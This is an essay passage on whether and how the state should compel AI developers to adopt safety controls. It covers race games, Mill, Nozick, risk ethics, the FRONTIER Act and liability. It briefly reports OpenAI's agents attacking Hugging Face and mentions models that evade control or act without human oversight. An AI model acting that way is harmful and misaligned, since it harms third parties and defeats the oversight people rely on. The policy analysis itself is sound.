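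Researchers who model the race have also assumed a conflict. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The only drawback of unsafe development is a risk, which builds up over the race, that the winner will suffer a setback. These payoffs are a modelling choice and aren't evidence of what real companies face.

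According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), otherwise responsible actors could cut corners because they worry that the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. In the game, this means that the 3 rises towards 5 as models become more powerful. A company could then honestly promise to be careful and find a year later that it would give up much more by keeping the promise.

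### Mistakes among developers who mean well

James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed in "Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government" (1995). Kavka's perfect people always do what they sincerely believe to be right. But their knowledge is limited and their moral views differ, so they come to different conclusions about what to do. Each then has a conscientious reason to act on a judgement the others think is wrong. They need somebody to settle such disputes, and the settlement has to bind people who still disagree with it.

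Disagreement among AI developers about how much risk to accept is dangerous when any one of them can make a choice that affects everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper of that name. Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and one release is enough to do the damage. The model is unsafe, but each developer, who studies it honestly and wants no advantage over the others, has an independent 10% chance of judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. With ten developers, that chance is 65%.

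The developer who releases is the one who erred most on the side of optimism. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The 41% depends on the mistakes being independent. Developers who run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors always coincided, the chance would fall back to 10%. The curse also applies only when the other developers can't undo a release. It therefore applies better to a model anyone can download than to one a company can withdraw from its own servers, though even a short release could let attackers do some harm.

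Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should conform to what the group would decide, for instance by a majority vote, but they don't conclude that the state must step in. If a release needed three of the five developers to judge the model safe, the chance of a wrong release would be under 1%. Sincere developers could agree to such a vote without being compelled. But a developer who loses the vote and still thinks the model is safe may believe it is withholding a cure or a defence against hackers for no good reason. Like Kavka's conscientious dissenters, it might break a rule that carries no penalty.

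Giving too many bodies a veto causes the opposite mistake of blocking a safe model. Suppose a model is safe, and each of five bodies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any of them can block the release, the public loses a safe model 41% of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for making the decision jointly, and it counts against requiring several separate approvals as much as against letting five developers each decide alone whether to release.

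### What a developer owes to those who hold back

The payoff argument is that a fine would benefit the developers. A different argument is that a developer who won't hold back is treating the others unfairly. H. L. A. Hart put this argument in its basic form in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), where he held that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited from their doing so. Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play, adding the conditions that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits.

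Suppose four developers each delay a release by three months to finish their safety tests, which helps keep the public's trust in AI. A fifth developer releases at once, benefits from that trust and wins customers because the others are waiting. Hart and Rawls can explain why this is wrong even if the fifth developer's model turns out to be harmless.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, each spending a day telling stories and playing records. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came. Like the business in Simmons's comparison, your neighbours can't demand anything in return for something you never asked for, even if you enjoyed it. Nozick also thought that a version of the principle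 that avoided such cases would still leave them needing your consent.

Rawls's condition about accepting benefits answers part of this. The person at the window merely received the broadcasts, whereas a developer that signs the White House Accord and advertises itself as one of the responsible companies has sought the benefit. The condition doesn't cover a developer that never joined. George Klosko, in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), tried to cover that case by arguing that some goods, such as defence, are so important that we may presume everyone wants them. Protection from an engineered epidemic seems to qualify more easily than broadcast records and stories.

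Fair play has limited use here, even if Nozick is wrong. It requires an existing scheme whose members already bear its burdens, so it is better at justifying pressure on the last company to join than on the first four to start. Under fair play, the right to apply that pressure also belongs to the other developers. If all five agreed to go fast, none would be treating the others unfairly, whatever they did to everyone else.

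### How developers and their staff use the argument

Amodei argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He explains that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws because nobody knew enough about the risks to write anything stricter, and that the risks are now plain. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, a power that Anthropic set out in a legislative proposal at the same time. Most of his argument rests on danger to the public rather than on assurance about what other developers will do, so it would apply just as well if Anthropic were the only AI company.

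The competition comes in with the September essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks more acute. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
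2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. In the game, they raise *p* because rivals have less need to guess. He also says that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which corresponds to moving from 0 to 4 in the game. But he doesn't think voluntary coordination is enough. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as preferring regulation of all American frontier companies, since it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

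Staff at the companies had already made a similar point in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios reports that they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for labs' inability to slow down alone. OpenAI helped to shape the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories want the ability to slow development and are not asking for a stop or a pause. They therefore agree with the assurance argument that competition keeps labs from slowing down alone, but their letter only indirectly supports making developers pass controls before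 release.

The industry could theoretically stop the work it was asking Washington to stop, which is a common complaint about the letter, according to The AI Daily Brief. But no company can make that decision for the others, and an agreement among them might be illegal. The American law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions from antitrust law give only partial protection. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies, who question whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

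It is reasonable to suspect the motives of developers who ask for regulation. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates the step that binds Anthropic from the two that would also bind its competitors. Taking in evaluators costs money and means giving up some secrecy, so it is a credible sign of good faith. Asking the state to limit everyone's pace is something a cartel would do as well. The game offers no way to distinguish concern for safety from a cartel's motives, because in both cases the companies ask for a restriction that benefits them. The details of a rule are more useful evidence. A duty to test for help with biological weapons is hard to explain as a way of keeping prices up, while a cap on how fast anyone may improve is easier to explain that way.

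Some evidence also counts against the claim that nobody can slow down alone. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread by competition. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made the difference, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

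If this worked well enough, compulsion would be unnecessary. Amodei doesn't claim that it works that well, and still calls the race to the bottom very real. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Six weeks may also be about as long as a leading company can wait without giving up too much. The delay suggests that being careful against fast rivals isn't always as bad as the 0 in the table, at least for short periods, but it is little evidence of whether a company would wait six months.

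### Assurance without a state

Groups have often solved assurance problems without relying on a government. Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers have shared mountain pastures for centuries under a rule that nobody may send more cows up in summer than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines violators and keeps half of each fine. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers draw lots for fishing spots and then move one spot along each day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. They enforce this themselves, since a fisher who finds someone in his spot has good reason to object.

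These examples count against the view that only a state can provide assurance. But they don't show that assurance needs no penalties, since the Törbel official can fine people. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences. They also need outside authorities to respect the users' right to make their own rules. Antitrust law currently gives American AI developers reason to doubt that they have this right. The government would have to give them permission to organise before it could expect them to govern themselves.

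Unlike many groups, frontier developers have the advantage of being few in number, and embedded evaluators could monitor them. It is less clear what would happen after the evaluators found a problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

A group that polices itself will tend to aim for the level of care that suits its own members. Farmers who overgraze a shared meadow harm themselves, but most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work for any developer.

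Repeated dealing can also provide assurance. Suppose the companies play the conflict version of the game, where going fast against a careful rival has a payoff of 5, again with each new model. Each is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A company that goes fast first gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Staying careful is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3, which is a modest requirement. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 58%.

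In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that this kind of cooperation breaks down in AI development because it requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary releases, which happen every few months and in public. The argument is more plausible for internal use, which rivals can't see, and for a race that one company might win outright, since a company that expects the next model to decide the race has no future cooperation to lose.

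OpenAI committed in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recounts. If every developer made this promise and kept it, the end of the race would be much less dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether its rival's values were good enough, when it had the most to lose by deciding that they were.

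### Rivals abroad

A national law can't fine a foreign developer for what it does in its own country. This is a problem for the assurance argument, because a fine above 2 makes a domestic company careful whatever its rival does. If the rival is abroad and goes fast, the company gets 0 when it could have had 2 by going fast too. The law would have removed the company's freedom to protect itself without providing the assurance that was supposed to justify doing so.

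The objection is too strong if it means that a country has no control over foreign developers. It can make them pass the same controls before they sell to its citizens, as it does with imported cars, so domestic companies needn't lose their home market to less careful competitors. But those competitors can still sell in other countries, and import rules do little to keep out a model that anyone can download.

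The objection that controls help foreign rivals is serious against a long pause but fairly minor against a two-week test, because longer controls set developers back more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that the most discussed American safety bills focus on measures such as requiring the largest companies to disclose what their models may and may not do. Publishing that information would hardly affect who wins a race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by contrast, includes the option of a compulsory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, even those that companies use only internally.

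It also matters how far behind the rivals are, and supporters of regulation contradict each other on this. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a national lead isn't worth giving up safety rules for, because it won't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that American companies can slow down without losing their lead because China is too far behind. Abiri's figures could also be used against regulation, since a delay of a few months could be enough to lose such a small lead.

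Slowing down at home might slow foreign developers too. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists, as one of the deciding questions, how much American progress contributes to Chinese progress through published research and leaks. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that coordination among American labs would probably hold back open models elsewhere, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If it is right, the foreign rival's speed isn't fixed, and the domestic company would do better than 0.

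Amodei's answer in June was a coalition of democracies that would share chips and safety standards, deny chips to their adversaries, and gradually make joining more attractive than staying outside. The coalition would extend the reach of the rules but leave China out at first. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which called the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

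An agreement with China would be the direct solution, and in some models self-interest alone is enough to produce one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and one that is behind. It assumes that the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of the result, and that the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being the only one to do it, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. The third is the assurance problem again, this time between states. In the model, the fourth ends when the country behind takes the danger more seriously, and cutting off its chips doesn't help. So the White House's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents could do more for an agreement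 than its modest scope suggests.

Each side would still need to know whether the other was keeping its word. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two states and sets the value of keeping it at 1. The first state to cheat has about an even chance of winning the race if the other notices quickly, and a much better chance otherwise. For example, winning might be worth 2 and losing nothing, with a 20% chance that an uncontrolled race ends in disaster for both. Cheating is then worth 0.8 if the other side notices at once, which is less than keeping the agreement is worth. If a long head start raises the chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth about 1.3, which is more.

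Quick detection may be hard to arrange. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Releases are much easier to see, so two governments that can't yet verify limits on training could still agree not to let their companies release certain models before testing them. Each could check much of this by using the products the other's companies sell.

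## The view that compulsion is owed to the people put at risk

A careful driver who would hate to hurt anyone still needs a licence, because it protects other people on the road, who can't inspect her motives and never agreed to rely on them. Supporters of compulsory controls can make the same argument about a well-meaning developer. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer's good intentions won't reduce the harm to the victims, most of whom will have had no dealings with the company.

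Unlike the assurance argument, the argument from risk to others applies even to a developer with no competitors, whether or not that developer shares the aim of safety.

### Mill on poisons and an unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill gave this argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people must answer to society only for conduct that damages the interests of others, which society may punish, by law or by public opinion, if it thinks its own protection requires this. In chapter 4, he extends the point from damage to "a definite risk of damage". A company's release of a model capable of helping a terrorist probably falls outside the conduct that Mill wanted to keep free of law.

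Mill thought that harm to others can justify interference but doesn't always do so. Whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, yet society is better off letting people compete. So the law should not stop a developer from ruining a rival by building a better model.

One of Mill's examples resembles the argument from a shared aim. A man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". A developer doesn't desire a disaster either, so perhaps stopping its release only helps it get what it wants. But Mill allows force only when the danger is certain. If the bridge might hold, the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, and others may only warn him.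 Developers and officials usually disagree about how likely a disaster is, so the example does little to justify compulsion.

The example of the man on the bridge gives developers little help either, because he risks only his own life. If he were driving a lorry full of explosives over a bridge with houses underneath, the people in the houses would have a claim to stop him even if the bridge would probably hold.

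Poisons resemble AI models more closely, because most buyers want them for harmless or useful purposes. Mill thinks the state would be right to ban poison if people used it only for murder. He would let the state make sellers label it, since no buyer can wish not to know that it is poisonous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. This hardly troubles an honest buyer but makes it much harder to misuse the poison undetected.

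Mill could readily accept a duty to publish a model's dangers, which is like labelling a poison. He might also accept a register of who uses a model's most dangerous capabilities, but he would have reason to be wary of licensing if it kept useful models from honest users. A register works only if the seller knows who the buyers are and the buyers fear punishment. Nobody can keep one for a model that anyone may download and copy, and someone who wants to start an epidemic may not fear prison. Mill's reasoning could therefore support stricter controls on some models than on poisons.

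Mill thought restrictions on selling poison threatened the liberty of the buyer rather than the seller. A developer that objects to pre-release controls would therefore have a better argument if it spoke for the customers who would have to wait than for itself. Mill also thought that because publicans profit from drunkenness, the state was justified in demanding guarantees from them that would otherwise infringe legitimate liberty. Developers earn money from releases, so the public has a similar reason to ask them for more than good intentions.

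Even so, Mill considered the power to prevent crime "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish it. Officials can truthfully describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate general-purpose models, because a power to stop any model that could contribute to a crime would apply to all of them. A model that can write software can also write malware, and one that can teach chemistry can teach it to a poisoner.

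Mill's other examples suggest a limit on compulsion. He would let the law punish a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of drunken violence, but wouldn't normally punish drunkenness in anyone else. He would allow only respectable people to sell drink, but wouldn't limit the number of beer houses just to make beer harder to get. The restrictions he accepts depend on evidence of a particular danger. A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would be harder to abuse than a rule against "unsafe" models.

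### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Nozick was more hostile to state power than Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts that he still believed late in life that a society may only force people to respect a set of negative rights. But he also thought people may forbid some risky acts before anyone gets hurt.

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether others may cross the boundary set by a person's rights as long as they compensate that person. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If that were always enough, a developer rich enough to provide it would be free to release any system it liked.

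Nozick doesn't think compensation is always enough, partly because of fear. If you hear that a neighbour broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, you might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. A system that permits such acts frightens many people who never become victims, and nobody compensates them for their fear. Compensation can also be unfair, since a person who acts first and pays later can keep all the gains, when the victim might have bargained for a share. And some injuries, such as death, may be impossible to compensate.

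But forbidding every act that lacks the victim's consent would go too far. It would punish people for accidents, and it would block valuable acts when the people affected are too many or too hard to find. For a risky act, Nozick considers three policies:

1. Forbid it, and punish it even if nobody gets hurt.
2. Permit it if the person responsible compensates those who get hurt.
3. Permit it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

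He doesn't find a precise rule for choosing among them. A release that could kill thousands of people seems to fit the first policy best. The developer can't ask everyone for consent or compensate the dead, and it might not be able to pay the survivors either.

People who forbid a risky act may owe compensation to the person they restrict. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know that in advance, and living without a car puts him at a serious disadvantage. The people the ban makes safer should compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.

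Nozick doesn't think that people who ban a risky activity owe compensation to everyone who loses from the ban. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. Residents near a factory owe its owner nothing for the profits he loses when they stop him from using an efficient but dangerous process. Driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life, so a ban on driving leaves an epileptic worse off than most people, but the factory owner can still make money in other ways, as everyone else has to.

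A frontier developer is much more like the factory owner. Very few companies release frontier models, and one that has to delay its newest model can usually keep selling its older ones. If a control left a start-up with nothing to sell, the start-up would have a better claim, because Nozick is willing to consider compensation for someone who loses his only way of earning a living. He admits that the principle is unfinished, and that almost any act looks normal under a vague enough description.

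Nozick developed these ideas while trying to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step. If Warren is right, people might still be entitled to defend themselves against a dangerous release, but the state would need a different justification for doing it on their behalf.

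### Why a right against every risk is too strong

Nozick considers the view that a risk violates someone's rights when its expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, reaches a set limit. But defenders of natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of one penny, so driving to work would violate the rights of people along the road.

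A right against every risk would forbid ordinary life, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Holm examines two replies in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). A defender of the right can say that only risks above some threshold violate it, or can accept that people may infringe it if they pay compensation. The first reply needs a reason for setting the threshold at a particular level. The second can bring the paralysis back, since drivers could hardly work out and pay what they owed to every pedestrian they passed.

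In "The Moral Significance of Risking" (2012), John Oberdiek argues that people can have a complaint about being put at risk even if no harm follows. Roughly, he thinks a risk takes away some of a person's safe options. A hidden trap on a path does this to a walker even if she never steps on it.

Adding up costs and benefits can permit risky activities such as driving if their benefits exceed their harms. But the total doesn't show who gains and who gets hurt. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians make no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same danger for the same purpose. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because the potential victims of an epidemic, unlike a developer's investors, didn't choose to take the risk.

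Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* proposes a compromise in which everyone has a right against exposure to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people endangered by other people's cars also travel by car. AI fits less well because the public doesn't impose any comparable risk on developers, so the fairness of the arrangement would have to come from what people get from the models. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that people who impose risks also have rights, and so have a claim against a rule that forbids too much.

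### The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, weighs total benefits against total risk. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

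Suppose a model would bring a country of 300 million people $50 billion in benefits, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million of those people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion in harm at $10 million a life, so the model easily meets the standard.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers one way to judge whether the people exposed could reject this standard. On his view, called contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person's objection is considered separately, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh one person's death.

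Each person in the example has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying in the disaster, which costs about $33 at the same value of a life. If everyone shares the benefits equally, each person gets about $167 in return. Most people would find it hard to object to that bargain. But if all the benefits go to 30 million customers and shareholders, the other 270 million people bear the same risk for nothing and can reasonably object, even though the total benefits and harms are the same. The Act's definition doesn't distinguish between these cases.

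A contractualist also has to decide when to compare people's objections. Before the release (*ex ante*), each person faces only a small chance of death. After a disaster (*ex post*), a million people have died so that others could gain $167 each, and their objection seems overwhelming. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the *ex post* perspective as viable, but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many permissible and valuable activities. Air travel, for example, occasionally kills someone on the ground, and that person's objection would also seem to outweigh each passenger's convenience. The *ex ante* perspective is therefore more usable as a standard, provided it accounts for who receives the benefits.

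The people put at risk could also object that the definition requires too little precaution. In the example, suppose another month of safety work would cost $2 billion and halve the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The work is worth doing, but the model meets the definition without it. Another provision of the bill makes large developers explain how they incorporate widely accepted best practices, which could lead them to do such work anyway.

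The comparison counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks. A model that contributed to 1,000 deaths in separate incidents could have no catastrophic risk under the definition. Other laws might deal with those deaths, but the comparison still makes the model look better than it is.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The advocacy group ARI objects that the Act leaves the initial cost-benefit analysis to developers, who have a strong incentive to release risky models. The Act would also require the largest developers to have an outside body assess their precautions, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. But an outside expert has no special authority to decide how many expected deaths a medical discovery is worth.

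Robert Dahl made a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Experts know more than the public about what a weapon can do, but decisions about its use also require moral judgements and trade-offs, in which experts have no special competence. This is the basis of the democratic claim that the public should decide how much risk from AI to accept. Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) explains why the public's decision should bind people who disagree with it. When people have to live under common rules and disagree about them, giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals. Someone who ignores the decision puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

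A safety test can separate expert judgement from public judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a certification scheme in which a model passes only if its failure rate is within a set limit. Someone outside the company must set that limit after public deliberation, and regulators and the people affected can then challenge it.

Developers don't necessarily ask the public about limits on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about them. The problem can also arise in government. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that most supporters of risk-based regulation don't acknowledge the value judgements in their ideas of risk. If the public wanted to choose the limits, it would still need technical help, because a limit has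 to refer to something that evaluators can measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of tying such limits meaningfully to harm.

A vote is also a poor substitute for the consent of everyone exposed to the risk. An epidemic that started with an American model would kill people in Kenya and Peru, who can't vote in American elections. Christiano's argument explains why outvoted Americans should accept the result, but it doesn't give Americans authority to accept the risk for foreigners. This is a reason to make the limit stricter than American voters would choose for themselves, or to set it with other countries.

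### What the state owes the developers it compels

The state has to treat developers' owners and staff, too, as free and equal people. Public-reason philosophers think that the state must therefore be able to justify coercion to those it coerces, but they disagree about what this requires.

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), holds that a rule has authority only if each person subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it, as judged by what that person would conclude after a fair amount of careful thought. People can have different reasons for accepting a rule, but if anyone's own values give them sufficient reason to prefer having no rule at all, it has no authority. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), gives individuals less power to defeat a law. He requires a justification that appeals to values shared by reasonable citizens, who accept that society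 should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people, though they may disagree about how to weigh those values.

A developer's owners might sincerely believe that licensing would delay medical research and cause more deaths than it prevented. They might still prefer a compulsory two-week test to no rule, partly because it would bind their rivals too. If a majority votes for the test, the test can meet the standards of Christiano, Gaus and Quong.

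If the majority votes for licensing, Christiano's account holds that the owners should comply because they had an equal say, as long as the law respects everyone's equal standing. On Gaus's account, the law lacks authority if the owners would still prefer no rule after careful thought. Quong would probably side with the majority, because protecting life is a shared value and reasonable people can disagree about how much delay it justifies. The sharpest conflict is therefore between democracy and Gaus's version of public reason, and it concerns strict controls much more than mild ones.

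Gaus's result depends on starting from the absence of a rule. The people exposed have good reason to reject that starting point, because it lets a developer endanger them without justifying the risk to anyone. But if each of them could veto a release, as the owners can defeat a law, one person with a good enough reason could stop a model that millions needed, and paralysis would return. A vote avoids this by allowing some people to be overruled. If the majority is cautious, they may include a patient who would gladly have taken the risk for an earlier treatment.

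## The view that the law should act after harm, not before release

The law could avoid the delay of pre-release controls by letting developers release what they like and making them pay for any harm that follows. This legal duty to pay, called liability, is still compulsion, since a court can seize the assets of a company that refuses. But a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model, and one whose models hurt nobody may never be taken to court.

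Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sums up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it" in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicts that companies will train their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) more carefully if they know they will be liable for what those agents do. The idea also appeals to the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

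A developer has its training records, the results of its own tests and reports from its users. If it expects to pay for a disaster, it has reason to search all of these for signs of danger and to take the precautions that are worth their cost. No official has to forecast which model is dangerous. (The developer still does, but it is usually in a better position to try.)

Liability also covers harm that a check at release would miss. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI blamed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly on a model it used only for internal research. Every developer that a court can reach also risks paying damages, which gives each some assurance about how the others will behave, much as the fine did in the game with two developers.

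### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than safety rules and when it works worse. His article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares them on four conditions:

1. Knowledge: do the people who create the risk know more about it than the government does?
2. Ability to pay: could they pay in full for the harm?
3. Escape: might they avoid a lawsuit?
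4. Running costs: what does each system cost to administer?

Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it best, can pay for the harm and can't avoid a lawsuit. Shavell thinks the ordinary accidents that end up in court mostly fit this description, but concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. A frontier model could cause both kinds of harm, such as by giving one customer bad medical advice and helping another start an epidemic.

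Developers know more than governments about the model itself. But the risk also depends on what people could do with the model's help, and a government may know more about that. A company's chemists might not recognise that a model's answer solves a problem that defeated earlier weapons programmes, because the records of those programmes are secret. Neither side knows much about abilities that nobody has discovered yet, and a company can't take precautions against a danger it hasn't thought of, however much it would have to pay in damages.

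Running costs favour liability, because courts cost little until someone sues, while a regulator has to review harmless releases along with dangerous ones. The saving is large for an activity like driving, which millions of people do. It is smaller for frontier models, which only a few companies release, and the biggest burden of reviewing them would probably be the delay. Lawsuits over AI could also be expensive, since each side would need experts to reconstruct why a model acted as it did. So this condition counts heavily against a long approval process but only mildly against a two-week test.

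### Who can sue, and whom

American courts have begun to let victims sue AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in 2024, alleging that its chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. The company argued that a chatbot is a service and so isn't covered by the law on defective products. The court let the case go ahead because she was complaining about design features, such as the lack of an age check, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman is suing over sexually explicit images that a chatbot made from photographs of her. She has sued only the developer, not the users who typed the requests, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

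Both plaintiffs know which company's chatbot was involved, but people who caught an engineered disease might never find out whose model the attacker used. The attacker could have consulted several models, or run a downloaded copy on a computer that the police never found.

Even when everyone knows which model was involved in the harm, several parties can blame each other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing the harm through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. He considers developers responsible for known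 kinds of failure even if they can't predict every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. His approach would help a court ask the right questions, but the victim would still need evidence about companies' internal decisions.

Contracts can also shift liability to customers. Dickinson Wright warns that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Someone who never signed those terms can still sue the provider, but a customer that loses its own data may have given up its claim. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would stop courts from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit liability, as Barnes & Thornburg describe in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

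### A company that can't lose enough

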